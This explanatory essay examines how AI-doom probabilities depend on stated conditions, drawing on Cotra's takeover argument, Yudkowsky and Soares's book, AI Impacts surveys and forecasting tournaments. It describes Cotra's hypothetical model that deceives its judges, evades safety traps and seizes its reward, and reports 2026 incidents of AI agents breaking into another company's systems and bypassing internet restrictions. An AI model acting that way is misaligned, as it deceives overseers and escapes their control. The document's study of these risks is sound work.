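Dario Amodei left it unclear whether his 25% takes safety work into account. Other people have stated their assumptions plainly, but readers often drop them and quote the conclusion as a forecast. This happens with two well-known claims, one that AI will probably take over and one that it will kill everybody. Both assume something like the present course, so turning them into forecasts requires estimating how likely that course is to continue.

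### Cotra's three assumptions

Ajeya Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, argued that AI systems are more likely than not to take over from humanity if three assumptions hold. She worked at Open Philanthropy, as Carlsmith did. By transformative AI, she means AI that speeds up research enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. She assumes that:

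- companies race, which means they train the most powerful models they can and don't pause before those models could defeat all of humanity;
- current training methods scale, so that larger models and harder tasks are enough to produce AI that can do frontier research by itself;
- safety effort is naive, which means companies work hard on everyday good behaviour but take only the most obvious precautions against a takeover.

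She has in mind a training method called "human feedback on diverse tasks". A model first learns to predict text and other data and to imitate people. It then attempts many kinds of task, and training adjusts it towards behaviour that earned high scores from human judges or automatic tests.

Cotra considers the second assumption plausible enough to examine. She makes the other two to find out what would happen if nobody took special precautions, "not because I believe they are true".

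To make her case, Cotra imagines a company called Magma that trains a model called Alex to do science. Alex can work out that it is being trained and what its judges like. The judges make mistakes, so Alex sometimes scores higher by telling them what they want to hear than by being honest. Magma can hire more thoughtful judges or set traps for dishonest behaviour, but Cotra expects Alex to learn to please the new judges and recognise some of the traps.

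In the lab this does little harm. Then Magma puts a huge number of copies of Alex to work on research, and they change the world so fast that people can't follow what they are doing. Eventually Alex can get more reward by seizing control of the scoring than by earning good scores. If training has given Alex a goal other than reward, Cotra thinks it could still achieve that goal better without humans in charge.

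The story depends heavily on the first and third assumptions. Because Magma is racing, it doesn't stop while Alex is still too weak to be dangerous. Its safety effort is also naive, so when Alex tries and fails to seize power early on, Magma penalises that behaviour and carries on. Cotra thinks the penalty would mostly teach Alex to wait until it could succeed.

### From the essay to an overall probability

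Cotra's essay gives no overall probability of a takeover. She says her story isn't her "mainline picture" of how transformative AI will arrive, because she expected slower progress and many specialised models that companies improve over years of use. She put the chance of transformative AI arriving within ten years at more than 5%, and thought her story was more realistic the sooner it arrived. She wasn't confident even in her conditional claim, and she wasn't arguing that a takeover is inherently very hard to avoid.

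A conditional claim like hers limits the overall figure only loosely. Suppose somebody puts the risk at 60% if all three assumptions hold, and thinks there is a 30% chance that they do. Futures in which they hold then contribute 0.3 × 0.6, or 18%, to the overall risk. The claim doesn't cover the other 70% of futures, so the overall risk could be anywhere from 18% to 88%. If the risk in those other futures is 10%, the total is 25%.

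Even the 30% is hard to estimate, because the assumptions are linked, as the three failures in the careless world are. Cotra points out that if companies race, the least cautious will set the pace, and safety efforts may be naive in practice.

Cotra had a good reason to argue for the conditional claim first. She had met machine learning researchers who thought her scenario was much more likely than she did, but thought the overall risk of power-seeking AI was much smaller. They must therefore have disagreed with her about what happens within the scenario, and discussing how governments would react couldn't have settled that.

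Her manager, Holden Karnofsky, made the same kind of claim. In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, he argued that disaster is likely by default if today's methods lead directly to powerful enough AI. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, he then rejected the view that "we're doomed" if transformative AI comes before anyone has worked out how to align it. Someone who read only the first piece could easily think he expects disaster.

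### If anyone builds it

Yudkowsky and Soares make a much stronger claim in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a sentence that Lawfare quotes, they write that if any group builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die. Yudkowsky set a similar condition in TIME in March 2023, when he wrote that the most likely result "under anything remotely like the current circumstances" was that everyone would die.

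The book's title keeps the "if" but leaves out the conditions about techniques and understanding. When the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked Soares whether superhuman AI would kill us all if we built it, Soares restored both conditions before answering. Others also drop the "if". BroBible's *Scientists Warn ‘Everyone, Everywhere’ Will Die Once Artificial Superintelligence Is Developed* changes it to "once", which implies that somebody will succeed. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, which introduces a video about the book, says the claim is about "the current trajectory".

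The difference is large. Suppose two people both accept the book's claim with 95% confidence, and count no other risk from AI. One expects a worldwide ban and sees only a 30% chance that anybody builds superintelligence with present techniques:

0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285

The other sees a 90% chance:

0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855

Their overall figures are 28.5% and 85.5%, although they agree completely about how dangerous the technology is. (The 95% is only an illustration. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* rejects the "99.999" percent that Hinton attributed to Yudkowsky, and calls that much confidence insane.)

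The calculation gets harder if people might build superintelligence in a better way. Say there is a 60% chance that they build it with present techniques, a 30% chance that they build it later with much safer ones, and a 10% chance that they never build it. If the risk with the safer techniques is 30%, the total is 66%:

(0.60 × 0.95) + (0.30 × 0.30) + (0.10 × 0) = 0.66

The book's claim supplies only the 0.95. Readers have to find the other numbers for themselves.

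BroBible quotes Yudkowsky and Soares as saying they would be surprised if superintelligence were still more than 20 years away. That suggests they think somebody will probably build it if the industry is left alone. But they are also calling for an immediate halt, and Ethics Unwrapped quotes them as saying "the situation is not hopeless".

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares heads, separates the question of what happens if someone builds superintelligence from whether anyone will build it soon. He considers the first "an easy call", in the book's phrase, but not the second. He says he and his colleagues predict "conditional doom, but also conditional hope".

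### A critic's 2.6%

Harms was replying to a blogger called Bentham's Bulldog, who had reviewed the book and put the risk of extinction or disempowerment from misaligned AI at 2.6%. The blogger got this figure by multiplying the chances that each of five things fails to save us. Some of those are things people would have to do, so the blogger may not disagree with the book as completely as the figure suggests.

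| What might save us | Chance that it does, if the earlier ones don't | Requires a change of course? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds AI that could seize power | 10% | Sometimes, since this includes a global ban |
| Ordinary training makes AI safe enough | 70% | No |
| Researchers invent better methods and developers use them | 70% | Yes |
| People catch AI doing something alarming, shut it down and ban it | 60% | Yes |
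| AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% | No |

The risk is the chance that all five fail:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026

The book's claim assumes that somebody builds superintelligence with today's methods, which removes the first and third rows. If nobody responds to warning signs either, only the second and fifth remain:

0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24

On roughly the question that the book addresses, then, the blogger's numbers imply 24%. He still disagrees with the authors, but 24% is about a quarter of 95%, whereas 2.6% is less than a thirtieth of it. Much of the apparent gap comes from his confidence in what people will do. (He might not accept the 24% himself. He gave his percentages for a world in which people do react, and some of them might change in one where they don't.)

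Harms objects particularly to the first row, calling it a bad take to say that p(doom) is low because we might stop. He is right if the number is used to argue about whether to have a ban, because counting the chance of a ban would make that argument circular. A forecast, however, should include that chance. If governments read the 2.6%, decide that the danger is small and do nothing, the estimate will be wrong because it included the chance that they would act.

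### Asking about present techniques

One way to avoid this confusion is to ask for both numbers. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a post prompted by Yudkowsky's objection to all such figures, suggests separating "p(Doom) if we build superintelligence soon under present conditions using present techniques" from "p(Doom) all-things-considered", because the difficulty of handling superintelligence and the competence of the people handling it are fairly different questions. "All-things-considered" here means unconditional, whether or not the speaker has allowed for other people's opinions. Bentham's Bulldog would give roughly 24% for the first and 2.6% for the second.

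A commenter wrote that nobody will build superintelligence with present techniques and that a lot depends on whether the techniques of the time are good enough, so the first number could drastically overstate the risk. He also expected people to quote that number as a forecast of the current trajectory, which for some forecasters is very different. He didn't object to asking how risky an unusually dangerous situation would be, as long as nobody confused the answer with a prediction.

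The second objection is hard to dispute, given what has happened to the book's title. The first is less certain. Harms also thinks there could be several fundamental changes in method before superintelligence, and he doubts that human feedback will play much part in building it. But new methods could make AI easier or harder to control, so a figure for present techniques might be too low unless safety methods improve at least as fast as methods for making AI more capable.

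The word "present" also refers to different techniques depending on when someone asks the question. In 2022 Cotra expected human judgement to be central to training. According to Harms, companies now use far more computing power on predicting text, on feedback from other AI models and on tasks that a computer can mark. Someone who answered 80% in 2022 and 60% in 2026 may have changed her mind about the danger, or may think the techniques have improved.

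"The present course" is just as ambiguous, because people disagree about where AI is going even without any new policy. In an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra said that those who fear a catastrophe tend to expect AI to transform society within a few years at most, perhaps within weeks, and want to stretch that to about ten years. Reasonable people who want to speed AI up tend to expect the change to take 50 or 100 years, and would like to cut it to 35. Some people in the two groups would be content with a similar pace. But when either group says that things are fine or terrible "by default", it can have a very different default in mind from the other.

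Another commenter under the same post estimates the risk separately for cases in which AI does or doesn't scheme against its developers, and for cases in which a responsible company has a three-year lead over its rivals. These separate estimates are more useful than a single figure for the present course because readers can see which changes would reduce the risk.

### When the warning changes the outcome

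Yudkowsky hopes that people will respond to what he says. He told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that someone has to say what is happening "and then see how the world responds". If the world does respond, the catastrophe may not happen, and a forecast that left out the response will have been too high.

A forecaster who includes the response has a different problem, because it depends on the number she publishes. Suppose the risk is 80% on the present course and 10% if people change it. Suppose also that people react in proportion to what they hear, so that a published figure of 30% creates a 30% chance of a change of course. If she publishes 80%, there is an 80% chance that they change course, and the risk falls to 24%:

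(0.2 × 0.80) + (0.8 × 0.10) = 0.24

So she corrects her figure to 24%. People relax, and the risk goes up to 63%:

(0.76 × 0.80) + (0.24 × 0.10) ≈ 0.63

The only number she can publish without making it wrong is about 47%, because a 47% chance of changing course leaves a risk of 47%. No real forecaster could predict the public's reaction this precisely. But the 80% and the 10% stay the same whatever she publishes, which is a good argument for giving the risk on the present course and clearly labeling it as such.

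A high number can also discourage people. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that someone may have a high p(doom) because they think the world can't prevent a catastrophe, or because they think it can but won't. The website warns that if most people mean the world won't, and everyone else hears that it can't, their numbers could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. In the example, if the published 80% convinced everybody that the situation was hopeless, nobody would change course and the risk really would be 80%.

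For the same reason, an extrapolation alone can't justify action. It estimates the risk on the present course, but people also need to know how much of that risk they could remove by changing course. If the risk is 80% on the present course and 10% on another, changing course removes 70 percentage points. If the risk on the other course is 75%, changing course removes only five.

These claims are also difficult to check afterwards. If people change course and nothing terrible happens, the warning may have been right about the course they abandoned, or it may have been wrong. Nobody can test the book's claim directly without building superintelligence. Cotra expected the evidence to stay ambiguous even as AI became very capable, because a safe model would pass the tests, and so would a dangerous one that behaved well until it had an opportunity to do harm.

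### The present course in 2026

In 2026 several AI companies changed their plans because of safety problems. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents probably broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it paused training of its most capable models after one of its agents got round restrictions on internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably kept within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

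Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling for the industry to coordinate on how fast it makes progress. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed, but US President Donald Trump did not. The Associated Press's *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) reports that Trump promised never to "stifle" AI and had said a few days earlier that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes".

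Cotra's first assumption was that companies wouldn't pause before their models could defeat all of humanity. The pauses so far don't show that it has failed, because a company can stop for a few weeks and still go on to build such models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, after putting it on hold. A pause is stronger evidence against racing if rivals join it and it lasts until the problem is solved.

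The pauses don't settle whether the third assumption holds, either. In Cotra's story, Magma also reacts when it catches Alex misbehaving, but it only trains away the behaviour it has noticed. OpenAI would be doing the same if it used its pauses only to penalise what its agents had done. If it found out why they had done it, or built controls that don't depend on their good behaviour, its safety effort would no longer be naive in Cotra's sense. OpenAI has said it will resume training only when it is confident that it has additional safeguards, which could mean either kind of response.

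Someone who puts the risk at 80% on the present course and 10% on another could have changed her overall forecast twice in response to the autumn's news. If the pauses and Amodei's essay raised her estimate of the chance of a change of course from 30% to 50%, her forecast would have dropped from 59% to 45%. If Trump's remarks then lowered that estimate to 40%, her forecast would have risen to 52%. She would also need to say which present course her 80% referred to. In June, the leading companies had not yet stopped training over such incidents, but by October the present course arguably included stopping when something went wrong.

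Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive can contain the same kind of condition. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo runs, assumes in its timelines that AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimates that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. If all progress stopped for two weeks and the trend then resumed, powerful AI would arrive two weeks later. A ban could delay it by decades, but the group's timelines assume that no such delay happens.

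Anyone who combines such a timeline with an estimate of the danger has to allow for this. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving within five years if only technical difficulty slows it down. She also thinks there is a 40% chance that companies or governments hold it back, in which case the chance of its arriving by then is 10%. Her unconditional probability is 34%:

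(0.6 × 0.50) + (0.4 × 0.10) = 0.34

If she gives the book's claim a 95% probability, and expects people to use present techniques and any catastrophe to follow quickly, her estimate of the risk over the five years is about 32%. Multiplying the 50% from her timeline by 95% would give 47.5%, but that leaves out the futures in which somebody slows AI down.

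## The AI Impacts surveys of researchers

Geoffrey Hinton and Dario Amodei speak only for themselves when they give a figure. For the opinion of AI researchers more broadly, journalists often quote a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research group. The latest survey took place in December 2024, and its results were published in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the researchers gave an average chance of 18.3% that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median of the same answers was 10%. Earlier surveys in the series show that small changes to the question can change both figures.

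### Who takes part

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, has run the survey four times. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. She invites people who have recently published at leading AI venues. The first two surveys used two conferences, and the surveys since 2023 have used five conferences and a journal.

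*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey in detail. The research team found email addresses for about 20,000 authors, offered them $50 each, and got answers from 15% of those it could reach. In 2024, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, or about 10%. It then removed 472 people whom it had invited by mistake.

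To keep the survey short, AI Impacts shows each respondent a random selection of the questions. It also often assigns each person one of several versions of a question at random. The groups who see different versions should therefore hold similar opinions, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording is responsible. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts has also kept most questions almost identical from one survey to the next so that it can compare years.

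### Four ways to ask

In 2023 nearly all respondents answered a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They had to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide a probability of 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

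Each respondent also got one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Half gave a probability that "future AI advances" will cause it. A quarter answered the same question for the next 100 years only. The remaining quarter gave a probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" will cause it.

| Event | Answers in 2023 | Median | Mean | Mean in 2022 |
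|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run effect of HLMI is extremely bad, supposing HLMI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 14% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 15.7% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | Not asked |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 20.5% |

Only the first row is conditional on a particular technology. Such estimates usually come out higher than unconditional ones, but here the conditional mean is much lower. One possible reason is that AI could do the damage before it reaches the level of HLMI, as a commenter argued under the announcement of the results that AI Impacts posted on LessWrong. But that can't explain much of the gap. Suppose the respondents think HLMI has an 80% chance of ever existing. To get from 9% to 16.2%, they would have to put the risk at 45% in the worlds where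 it never does:

(0.8 × 0.09) + (0.2 × 0.45) = 0.162

The format of the questions is a likelier cause. The HLMI question asks respondents to divide their probability between disaster and four other outcomes, two of them good, while the other three questions mention only the disaster. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to this framing. The difference in means gives them some support, but the medians don't, since they were 5% either way. Another possible cause is that some respondents don't count disempowerment as "extremely bad".

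Even the trend depends on the wording. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' average estimate fell by more than a third on the HLMI question but rose slightly on the question about AI advances.

Press reports can mix up the versions. Gizmodo reported a 5% chance that AI "will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". Loss of control appeared only in the version with a median of 10%, and none of the three direct questions was about extinction alone.

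### The middle answer and the average answer

For the 100-year version, the median was 5% and the mean was 14.4%. Ten hypothetical answers of 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 60% would give the same results. The middle two answers are both 5%, so the median is 5%. The answers add up to 144, so the mean is 14.4%. The two highest answers contribute 100 of those 144 points. If the highest answer were 90% instead of 60%, the mean would rise to 17.4% but the median would stay at 5%.

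Whether to use the median or the mean depends on the purpose. The median describes the researcher in the middle of the field and is hard to distort, since a careless answer of 100% moves it no more than an answer of 11% would. For a bet, the mean is better if each respondent is equally likely to be right, as with Alex Bates's possible worlds. But anyone who thinks the people who gave extreme answers misread the question has a reason to trust the mean less.

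Median probabilities for a set of outcomes also may not add up to 100%. In the 2016 survey, the medians for the five outcomes of HLMI were 20%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). These add up to 80%, although each respondent's five answers were supposed to add up to 100%, in which case the means would have too.

A median can also exaggerate a change. Between 2023 and 2024, the median for the general question about AI advances doubled from 5% to 10%, but a headline saying that researchers' estimate had doubled would be misleading, because the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median often stays at 5% and then jumps to 10% when a few more respondents answer 10% or higher. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the version of the question. Portfolio reports that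 51% did so in 2024 across all three versions combined.

The researchers disagree widely, which neither number shows. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania gives the quartiles for December 2024 as 1%, 10% and 25%, so about a quarter of the respondents said 1% or less and about a quarter said 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

### A narrower event with a higher probability

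In 2023, the mean probability given for extinction from human inability to control AI was 3.2 percentage points higher than for extinction from AI advances in general, and the median was twice as high. A consistent person can't give the control version a higher probability, because any extinction caused by inability to control AI is also caused by an AI advance. The general version also covers other cases, such as people using a perfectly obedient AI to kill everyone.

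Each respondent saw only one of these versions, so nobody contradicted themselves. Chance could have put more worried people in the control group, but with groups this large and answers this spread out, it would produce a gap of 3.2 points or more in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. The gap in 2022 was 4.8 points in the same direction, although those groups were small enough for chance to explain it.

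The doubled median is weaker evidence than it looks. In the control version, 51.4% of people gave at least 10%, so the median only just reached that figure.

Most of the gap in means therefore probably comes from the wording. Naming a cause gives people a story to imagine, and psychologists have found that people often rate a detailed story as more likely than a vaguer one that includes it. Some respondents may also have read the question as conditional, as "given that humans can't control AI, how likely is extinction?" Someone who sees a 40% chance that people fail to control AI, and a 25% chance of catastrophe if they do fail, would answer 10% to the intended question but 25% to the misread one. If every respondent held these views and one in five misread the question, the mean would rise by 3 points, almost exactly the gap in 2023.

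This undermines the argument in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that if the median researcher gives 5% in the 100-year version, the median for all time must be at least 5%. The argument is sound if respondents answer consistently. But the median for the control version in 2023 was 10%, so by the same logic the median for AI advances in general should have been at least 10%. When AI Impacts asked about that directly, it was 5%.

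The 100-year limit itself made little difference. The mean was 1.8 points lower with it than without, a gap that chance could produce. Respondents may think nearly all the danger falls within 100 years, or they may not have paid much attention to the limit.

Wording matters even more when researchers estimate dates. In 2024 the respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042, but when AI Impacts asked about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, the date was 2098. In 2023, respondents asked for the year by which HLMI becomes 50% likely gave answers averaging 17 years away. The equivalent was 34 years for those asked for the probability of HLMI by certain years. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI differed nearly a millionfold between two ways of asking. The estimates were far lower when the graduates first saw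 the odds of other rare events.

That experiment raises the possibility that a researcher who says 5% would give a far smaller number after seeing a few such examples. Grace and colleagues think researchers' training might protect them from the worst of this effect. They add that respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers, which makes it unlikely that more examples would lower the answers drastically. This argument works only if those respondents started out with views like everyone else's. If they thought about AI risk because they were already worried, we can't learn much from their answers about how reflection would change the other respondents' answers.

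### What respondents had to assume for themselves

None of the extinction questions specified whether respondents should allow for other people's opinions. Taken literally, "What probability do you put on" asks for an all-things-considered estimate, but a researcher with a few minutes to spare may well write down her own first impression.

The 2023 survey offers some evidence about whether respondents deferred to the field or gave their own impressions. AI Impacts asked 671 respondents how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive, and 56% answered "a moderate amount" or "a lot". Someone who had deferred completely to the field would see no disagreement. Although the question was about timing rather than risk, the answers suggest that many respondents report something close to an independent impression. That improves the average because it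 limits double counting.

AI Impacts also didn't tell respondents whether to count future safety work and regulation. The imaginary forecaster could have answered the 100-year question with 12.5% or 20%, depending on whether she counted them. A reader of Hanania's newsletter said that some low answers surely allow for the chance that governments ban or restrict the technology. If so, citing a low average as an argument against regulation would be circular.

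AI Impacts does tell respondents who estimate the arrival of HLMI to assume that science "continues without major negative disruption". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study that also set a condition for estimates of risk. Assuming business as usual, its 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The final figures probably include some deference, because this was a Delphi study, in which people answer in several rounds and usually see a summary of the group's answers in between. They can't substitute for AI Impacts' figures, because the experts' examples of a catastrophe began at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

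### Whether the respondents are typical

The most common complaint about the surveys is that few people answer them. Grace replies in the FAQ that a 15% response rate is normal or better for a survey of this size. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but implied about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. A similar survey of AI researchers in 2025 had a 4% response rate.

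A low response rate does the most harm when people's opinions affect whether they answer. To limit this, Grace described the topic in the 2023 invitation as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Few people quit after discovering the subject, as 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Grace calculates that the median would still be 5% even if those who quit or skipped questions were all among the least worried.

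Grace found that respondents who had given the social effects of smarter-than-human machines "a little" thought or less gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as everybody else, so committed worriers can't be responsible for that figure. Only 10.3% of respondents called the subject a particular interest of theirs. Critics could question the value of guesses from people who have hardly considered the subject. Grace treats the answers as rough estimates. She thinks they are useful mainly because they disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

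The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. However, women took part at about two thirds of the usual rate, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to answer, but their median for extinction or disempowerment was higher, so including more of them would have made the results more alarming.

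These replies support the 5% median well, but they support the other figures less. Suppose the tenth of respondents with a particular interest put the risk at 50% on average, and everyone else at 12%. The mean is then 15.8%. If such people make up only 3% of the field, the true mean is 13.1%. The 10% median from 2024 is even more fragile. With 51% of respondents at or above 10%, adding three unworried researchers for every hundred respondents would bring the median below 10%.

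The sample may also miss some well-informed people. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where it finds names. The answers were also 21 months old when the results came out.

All of these people answered quickly and without any reward for accuracy, unlike forecasters who have incentives and time to deliberate.

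### Why the researchers disagree

AI Impacts measures how much researchers disagree. Severin Field tried to find out why they disagree in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at the NeurIPS conference, and got 111 responses. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Although the title mentions P(doom), respondents answered the main questions by rating their agreement on a five-point scale, not by giving a probability.

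Participants first rated how well they knew four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety. They then rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Field drew the statements from objections that AI researchers had raised in earlier interviews. Finally, each participant read one of four short passages and rated the statements again. Three of the passages were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI.

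The answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that it would have no goals of its own, that people could switch it off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. This could explain some of the spread in the AI Impacts answers, since someone who is sure that people can always switch an AI off has little reason to give human loss of control more than a tiny probability.

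The two groups still had a lot in common. Field found that 77% of participants thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought such risks were generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both. These views are consistent, since someone who puts the risk at 3% and keeps hearing 50% can think that it deserves attention and that others exaggerate it.

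Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. Only 21% of participants knew at least a fair amount about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation and power. Among those who knew at least a fair amount about scalable oversight, the supervision of AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

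But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single AI safety fellowship, which would strengthen any link between fearing AI and knowing about its dangers.

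The reading exercise tested the explanation more directly, and the passages barely changed anyone's mind. Reading one excerpt for a few minutes is a weak intervention, and only 87 people got far enough for its effect to be measured. Still, if unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, the warnings should have changed people's views more than the news article did, and Field found no clear difference.

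## The Forecasting Research Institute's forecasting panels

Severin Field found that a few minutes of reading barely changed people's minds. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, had superforecasters and experts argue for several months and estimate the chance of precisely defined disasters by fixed dates. It didn't ask them to assume that AGI arrives or that nobody works on safety, so their answers are unusually close to unconditional estimates of a clear event.

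### The 2022 tournament

The institute called the project the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and ran it partly because of Toby Ord's table of estimates. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *#200*), Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explains that many people cited Ord's estimates, although they came from one person who wasn't an expert on every risk he listed. Karger wanted to know what a large group would say.

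The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and disease, according to a post Williams wrote with the institute. A commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* points out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspects that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

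*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (Clancy, 2023) describes the stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate online groups, and later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for a second round of debate. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout, but always submitted them individually.

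Karger says the team spent about six months on definitions. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. As Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes, even the Black Death might not qualify, because it killed about a fifth of the world's population over several decades. Extinction meant a fall in the human population to below 5,000. The medians for 2100 were:

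| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |

The rows are easy to mix up, even with such careful definitions. Speaking from memory in the interview, Karger gave 6% and 1% as the figures for extinction caused by AI, but those are the figures for extinction from any cause.

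Neither definition covers everything that counts as an existential catastrophe. Several teams argued that it would be extremely hard for an AI to kill all but 5,000 people, since uncontacted tribes alone have about 10,000 members. One team compared these tribes to raccoons, which humans have never bothered to exterminate. A superforecaster who expected AI to take over but leave remote villages alone could therefore honestly answer close to 0%.

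After the tournament, the organisers asked 78 of the superforecasters for the chance of human extinction by 2100, assuming AGI arrives by 2070. Their median was 1%, more than four times the 0.225% that the same people had given for extinction caused by AI. Much of the increase may come from asking about a different event rather than from assuming AGI, because the new question covered extinction from any cause, and the superforecasters' median for that was already 1% without the assumption.

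### Scoring a forecast that nobody can check

Forecasting tournaments usually reward people whose predictions come true, which doesn't work for an event in 2100. The institute instead used a method from *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021). The organiser divides good forecasters into separate groups and rewards each person for coming close to the other group's median. A forecaster who expects the others to research the question carefully does best by researching it carefully too.

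In their example, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each could answer 0 without trying, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three agree. They would win the same prize by agreeing on 0 as by agreeing on 500 million. But if Bob and Charlie know that at least one of the three always does the serious modelling, 500 million is the only answer that can win.

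Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast outcomes such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases less than a month ahead. One group could win a bonus for being close to what happened, another for being close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third by lottery. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the lottery group. On a measure that also included people's stated uncertainty, the group rewarded for matching the panel did slightly worse than the group rewarded for matching the outcome.

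None of those questions divided people into camps, as AI risk does. Suppose a forecaster privately believes the risk is 20% and expects the other group's median to be 1%. If she cares only about the prize, she should submit 1%. Karger and colleagues model someone who also cares about the truth, and whose loss grows with the square of her distance from each target. If she cares equally about both, her best answer is halfway between them:

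(20 + 1) / 2 = 10.5

If the prize matters nine times as much to her as the truth, her best answer is 2.9%:

(0.1 × 20) + (0.9 × 1) = 2.9

In their model, forecasters nevertheless report what they believe. The model assumes that everybody's evidence points to the truth on average, so each person expects the others to end up near her own best guess. But on AI risk, each camp knows that the other disagrees. Private information creates the same problem, because a forecaster who has read something important that the other group has missed earns more by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large groups, because if each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the information, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it.

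Participants in the tournament gave their own forecast and then separately predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say, which largely removed the temptation to shade their own answers. Bonuses depended on the predictions about other people's answers and on how persuasively participants explained their reasoning, so giving an honest forecast neither lost nor earned them money.

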